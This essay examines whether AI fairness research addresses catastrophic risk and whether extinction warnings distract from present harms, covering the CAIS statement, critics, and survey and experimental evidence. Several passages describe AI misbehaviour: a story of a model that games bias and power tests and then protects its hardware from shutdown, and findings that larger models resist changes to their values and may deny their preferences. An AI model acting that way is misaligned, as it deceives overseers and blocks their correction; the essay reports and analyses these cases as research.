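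| Version | English-speaking attackers it helps | Spanish-speaking attackers it helps | Total | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 | Holds |
| B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 | Holds |
| C | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 | Fails |

Version B passes the test even though it helps every attacker. Version C helps the fewest attackers but fails because it makes this kind of error with only one group. With ten cases in each group, a real auditor could not tell the difference from chance. Equalized odds checks whether error rates are equal across groups, regardless of how many errors occur or how much harm each one does. The attackers would hardly affect statistical parity, since ten requests in a million can change a group's refusal rate by at most a thousandth of a percentage point.

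The data also leave out the victims. Fairness measures compare groups of people a system makes decisions about, which here means the people typing the requests. Someone who dies in a pandemic on another continent never used the chatbot, so they belong to neither group.

Fairness tests are also poor at detecting a system that is only pretending to behave. In "Treacherous Turn", a story in the *Overview*, a company tests its new model for bias and keeps training it until it passes. The model has only learned to do well on tests, and once people depend on it, it secures some of its hardware against being shut off. But the company also tests whether the model takes more power than it needs, and the model passes that test too. The story is a warning about judging any system by how it behaves in tests, and it applies to safety researchers as much as to fairness researchers.

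### Where fairness research and safety research meet

The second premise is too strong for fairness research as a whole, which includes more than these measures. The exceptions mostly concern loss of control.

The *Overview*'s chapter on rogue AIs discusses hospital software that underestimated how sick Black patients were, a case from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. The *Overview* presents the software, alongside the boat-racing agent, as an example of proxy gaming. The label fits loosely, because the agent discovered a trick that surprised its designers, whereas the designers of the hospital software had chosen a bad stand-in for sickness. In both cases, though, the designers measured something other than what they wanted.

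Comparing groups exposed the mistake, because Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. An ordinary method of fairness research had therefore detected a badly specified goal, the problem that opens the *Overview*'s account of how people might lose control of AI. The method worked because the harm differed between groups. If the software had underestimated everyone's needs equally, the comparison would have revealed nothing.

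The *Overview* also discusses bias when it covers concentrated power. AI systems have learned racist and sexist views that are difficult to remove completely, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that powerful systems could lock in the moral errors of the time that produced them. They ask readers to imagine AI systems that had learned their values in the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with those values.

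CAIS has itself used a safety method to find a bias. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, with Hendrycks as the last author, asked language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put the options in both orders, repeated this for many pairs, and fitted a utility to each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. For N lives from country X, they fitted the curve

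U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

in which each additional life adds less than the one before. Two such curves give an exchange rate. If one Japanese life is worth as much to the model as N American lives, the curves are equal at those points, and since ln(1) = 0,

N = exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a_US)

N was roughly 10 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

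The figure of ten deserves some caution because the exponential magnifies small differences. If a_US were half as large and nothing else changed, the figure would rise from ten American lives to a hundred. The models could not answer that two options were equally good, though inconsistent answers would have averaged out to indifference. Choosing "A" on a questionnaire is also very different from deciding who gets an ambulance. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they could answer freely, but that test also used written questions rather than real decisions.

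Even if the exact rate is unreliable, unequal treatment of people by nationality is a standard subject of fairness research, and Mazeika and colleagues present their exchange rates as an application of ideas from earlier work on bias. They used the same technique to study loss of control. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which the researchers found reassuring. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, which is worrying if people need to correct them. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that current models actively resist correction.

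They then tried to change a model's values by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations not covered by the training. Hendrycks recommends a similar remedy in his textbook's section on fairness, where he wants the people a system affects to have a say in its design.

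## Does attention to extinction risk draw attention from present harms?

The fourth premise is that giving catastrophic risk more attention need not reduce work on ongoing harms. This became a public dispute on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction. That August, Brauner and Chan (2023) reported in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the most common complaint they had heard was that the Statement distracted people from present harms. Both had helped to draft the Statement and collect signatures.

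### What the signatories put their names to

In the 22-word Statement, the signatories call for making it "a global priority" to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", which they list alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of its release. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of Meta's leaders. The head of Google's centre for responsible AI also signed, so the list does not divide neatly into safety people and ethics people.

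CAIS explained in a preamble that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show worried experts how many others shared their concern. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, expressed hope of moving extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of views people can hold in public without seeming extreme.

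The Statement leaves out how AI might cause extinction, how likely this is, when it might happen and what anyone should do about it. It mentions neither bias nor any other ongoing harm. Hendrycks told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that the brevity was deliberate, because the signatories might not agree on the most likely dangers or the best remedies. As a result, a reader cannot tell whether "extinction from AI" includes a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus, or whether the omission of bias implies that it is considered unimportant.

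In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) called dealing with present harms "crucial" and quoted Hendrycks on immediate risks such as misinformation. But the press release came from CAIS alone, while hundreds of famous people signed the one-sentence statement it announced.

### Hendrycks's answer that week

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called the Statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker thought it distracted the public and regulators from concrete harms, including exploited labour and stolen data. Hendrycks said in the same article that it would be reckless either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them.

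Hendrycks also told O'Brien that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI products while starting to address the "potential catastrophes around the corner". He compared this to nuclear scientists in the 1930s urging caution before anyone had built a bomb. He added that nobody was claiming the chatbots of the day posed this kind of danger.

Hendrycks argued that society can address both bias and extinction risk, and did not ask anyone to stop working on bias. His critics mostly doubted that society would do both. A writer in Undark conceded that it was possible in theory, but replied that money and attention are finite in practice, and that CAIS had seemed to admit as much by using the word "priority". That reads a lot into one word, since the Statement compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with discrimination. A government that took the Statement seriously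 could find the money in any part of its budget. The worry is more reasonable when applied to the time a legislature spends on AI, which is much more limited.

### Who is dangerous, and how soon

Lazar, a philosopher, Howard, an AI researcher, and Narayanan, later a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, replied to the Statement on the day of its release. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. In their view, the worst dangers of past technologies came from people who used them to gather wealth and power, and the executives who signed the Statement were best placed to do this with AI. They added that rules against future rogue systems might entrench these executives further.

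Hendrycks could accept the point about rogue humans, since malicious use is one of the four sources of risk in the *Overview*. The point counts against the wording of the Statement more than against his case. As for the executives, Brauner and Chan reply that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. This is a fair answer to the charge of an industry ploy. A company can still profit from a warning that academics sincerely believe, but the warning may be true even if it does.

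Lazar and colleagues also ask why the company heads among the signatories do not shut down their data centres if they think extinction is close. They conclude that most signatories must think runaway AI is some way off, and that present harms should therefore come first. This inference is hasty, because an executive who fears disaster may also believe that a rival would carry on regardless, a situation Hendrycks would call an AI race. Forecasts have also shortened. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, noted that the critical breakthrough was now often expected in less than ten years rather than in decades, and proposed that people stop calling the danger "long-term".

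### Finite laws and finite attention

The most detailed account of how distraction might work is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many dangers. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can focus on the same thing. On this account, treating extinction as a global priority would take attention and money from biased decisions and from AI's effects on workers and privacy.

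They add that rules written for one danger may make it harder to deal with another. Limits on the open release of models make sense for stopping an AI system from escaping human control, but could make it harder to keep AI transparent or prevent monopolies. They also object to requiring questionnaires about existential risk, because this might keep researchers from more pressing questions. Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet is such a questionnaire, although its fifteen items would take little of a researcher's time.

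Richards and colleagues accept research on existential risk but oppose making it a global priority, because they think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. They compare the argument for prioritising it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however small its probability, and to asteroid strikes, on which societies spend relatively little. Both comparisons fail if the probability is not small. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That estimate may be far too high, but a 5% chance of such an outcome would be reason to worry even without assuming an infinite loss. The disagreement about distraction is therefore partly about how likely extinction is.

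The medical ethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *AI and the falling sky* that extinction makes such good headlines that it receives more weight than it should and draws attention from immediate threats. They think this focus neglects AI's possible benefits, dangers unrelated to AI such as drug-resistant infections, and who will bear the burdens as societies come to depend on AI. They also note that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading defender of longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority), concedes that longtermism favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty.

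MacAskill's concession shows that some people who worry about extinction accept a trade-off. Hendrycks doesn't have to accept one, because the victims in his argument about engineered pandemics could be people alive today, so it doesn't depend on concern for distant generations. Jecker and colleagues come close to Hendrycks's stated position, since they recommend using a "wide-angle lens" and taking existential risk seriously together with other ethical concerns.

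### Have ethicists neglected large dangers?

Some critics also return the charge of neglect. Lazar and colleagues say that many people missing from the Statement's list of signatories had long been warning of societal-scale risks from AI "without receiving so much attention". The linguist Emily Bender rejects the idea of a split between safety and ethics. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop republished, she called talk of a "schism" ahistorical. She described her own side as concerned with both present harms and the risks that follow from wider use of automation, so on her account ethicists do consider future dangers, though different ones.

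This reply is persuasive for surveillance and concentrated power, which Hendrycks himself counts among the routes to catastrophe. Researchers who studied how governments track people with facial recognition were already working on a problem that could lead to a permanent police state. The reply is unpersuasive for pathogens, because research on facial recognition doesn't help prevent someone from making a virus.

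### A defence that weakens the charge

Hendrycks and colleagues answer the distraction objection in the questions at the end of the *Overview*. They say society can address both kinds of risk at once, just as it studies many diseases at the same time and works on both climate change and nuclear war. They also argue against waiting. Citing a report on aircraft for the US Department of Defense, they say that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development, after which bad design choices are hard or impossible to undo.

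The comparison with climate change and nuclear war shows that a society can work on two large problems at once, but those problems have largely separate experts and ministries. AI safety and AI ethics often depend on the same experts and ministries, so they might compete for attention even if work on both continues.

Hendrycks and colleagues give a stronger reply in section 6, which discusses how risks connect. Disinformation already does damage, and could get so bad that people no longer agree on basic facts. Unequal power could lead to a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Automation could leave people too dependent on machines to take back control. They conclude that it makes no practical sense to reduce existential risk while ignoring other harms, because ignoring them makes them seem normal and lets society "drift into danger". They want broad measures as well as technical research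 on control.

If they are right, distraction is much less of a worry, because money spent on either kind of harm helps with both. But it also becomes harder to accuse AI ethics of neglect, because people who study disinformation and surveillance would have been working on catastrophic risk all along, even if they didn't call it that. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the harms of existing systems can magnify other existential risks without anyone building a superhuman machine. Richards and colleagues use the same idea to reach the opposite conclusion from CAIS, that there is less need to make extinction a priority if fixing present problems also makes it less likely.

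The second premise (that fairness research does not address catastrophic risks) is therefore in tension with the fourth, because a closer connection between the two kinds of harm makes the fourth easier to defend and the second harder. Hendrycks can keep both by saying that the connection is strong for some dangers and weak for others. The *Overview* supports this reading, because it says that keeping control of AI needs proportionally more technical work than the other risks do. This leaves a narrower complaint, that work on present harms does little about pathogens or deceptive AI systems.

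### What readers of alarming headlines worry about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

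Participants in one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

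As expected, the alarming headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate risks, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows the effects on those ratings. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

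| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects run opposite to what the distraction hypothesis predicts, although only one of the six is statistically clear. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly misses the conventional threshold for significance. That alone is not enough reason to discount it, but the drop also did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one. The published effect and its unadjusted P-value imply a 95% interval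 of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the third experiment. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a drop as large as 0.42 is not very plausible.

Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make ordinary readers stop worrying about bias.

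But a participant can rate both kinds of risk ten out of ten, whereas a foundation can't give the same dollar to two organisations and a doctoral student can't write two dissertations. The experiments did not test competition for funding, research careers or legislators' time, which is what most critics have in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the results count against distraction in individual minds but leave open how institutions set agendas and spend money.

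### Grants, laws and summits

Häggström, who says his own contributions are mostly on the safety side, explains why the effect on institutions could go either way. If the total attention to AI's dangers is fixed, more for safety means less for ethics. But alarm about extinction might increase the total. Suppose officials spend 100 hours a month on these dangers, 20 of them on catastrophic risk and 80 on ongoing harms. If the share for catastrophic risk then doubles to 40%, ongoing harms keep their 80 hours only if the total grows to 133. In general, when the share rises from s to s′, the total must grow by a factor of

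(1 − s) / (1 − s′)

for the other field to lose nothing. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the formula shows that "both fields are growing" and "one field is crowding out the other" are claims about the same two quantities.

The early evidence on funding is mildly reassuring. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. Baker's institute got $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so these grants may partly reflect what they thought before the Statement.

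*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds most of them unsupported. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Critics also say that such talk leads politicians to legislate for the future, but California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The paper still allows for some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may be a priority for someone worried about current harms and look useless to someone worried about extinction.

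The veto is weaker evidence now that California has a law on frontier AI. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he is not neutral. At least one event fits the critics' account. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits focus on global warming rather than habitat loss. That explains the choice of topics, but those roundtables still spent their time on one set of risks.

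Some legislators have shared the critics' worry. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears for human existence distract them. The Lords' list of more immediate dangers included cyberattacks, which Hendrycks considers a possible cause of catastrophe.

### Proposals to drop the division

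The distinction between present harms and extinction risk may not be worth keeping if people cannot agree on which side a cyberattack belongs. Brauner and Chan call the choice between ongoing harms and extinction a "false dichotomy" because they share some causes. Developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards them for releasing systems early. Brauner and Chan give the example of the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social impact.

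Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, also object to the vocabulary, because reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased policing system is no threat to the people it targets. They want institutions with departments for different risks, experiments to test disputed claims such as whether attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms, and public acknowledgment when the other side is right. They accept that the two groups also disagree on substance, including how likely AI systems are to escape control and whether to help the greatest number of people or those who are worst off.

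In surveys, experts seem less divided than the public argument suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study of 272 experts, who each chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The top three include concerns from both camps.

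*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which maps 3,555 papers from the two fields, distinguishes several ways of handling the tension, including "compartmentalized coexistence" and "critical bridging", meaning joint work on shared problems. Hendrycks takes the first approach in his textbook, which leaves many present harms to other writers, and argues for the second in section 6 of the *Overview*. Roytburg and Miller also favour bridging, through shared research programmes and conferences.

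Independent audits are perhaps the easiest place to start, since people concerned about present harms and people concerned about extinction both want them. Brauner and Chan note that auditors have already found bias in facial recognition and could also look for systems that undermine human control. An auditor with a month to examine a model would still have to decide how to divide that time between the two.
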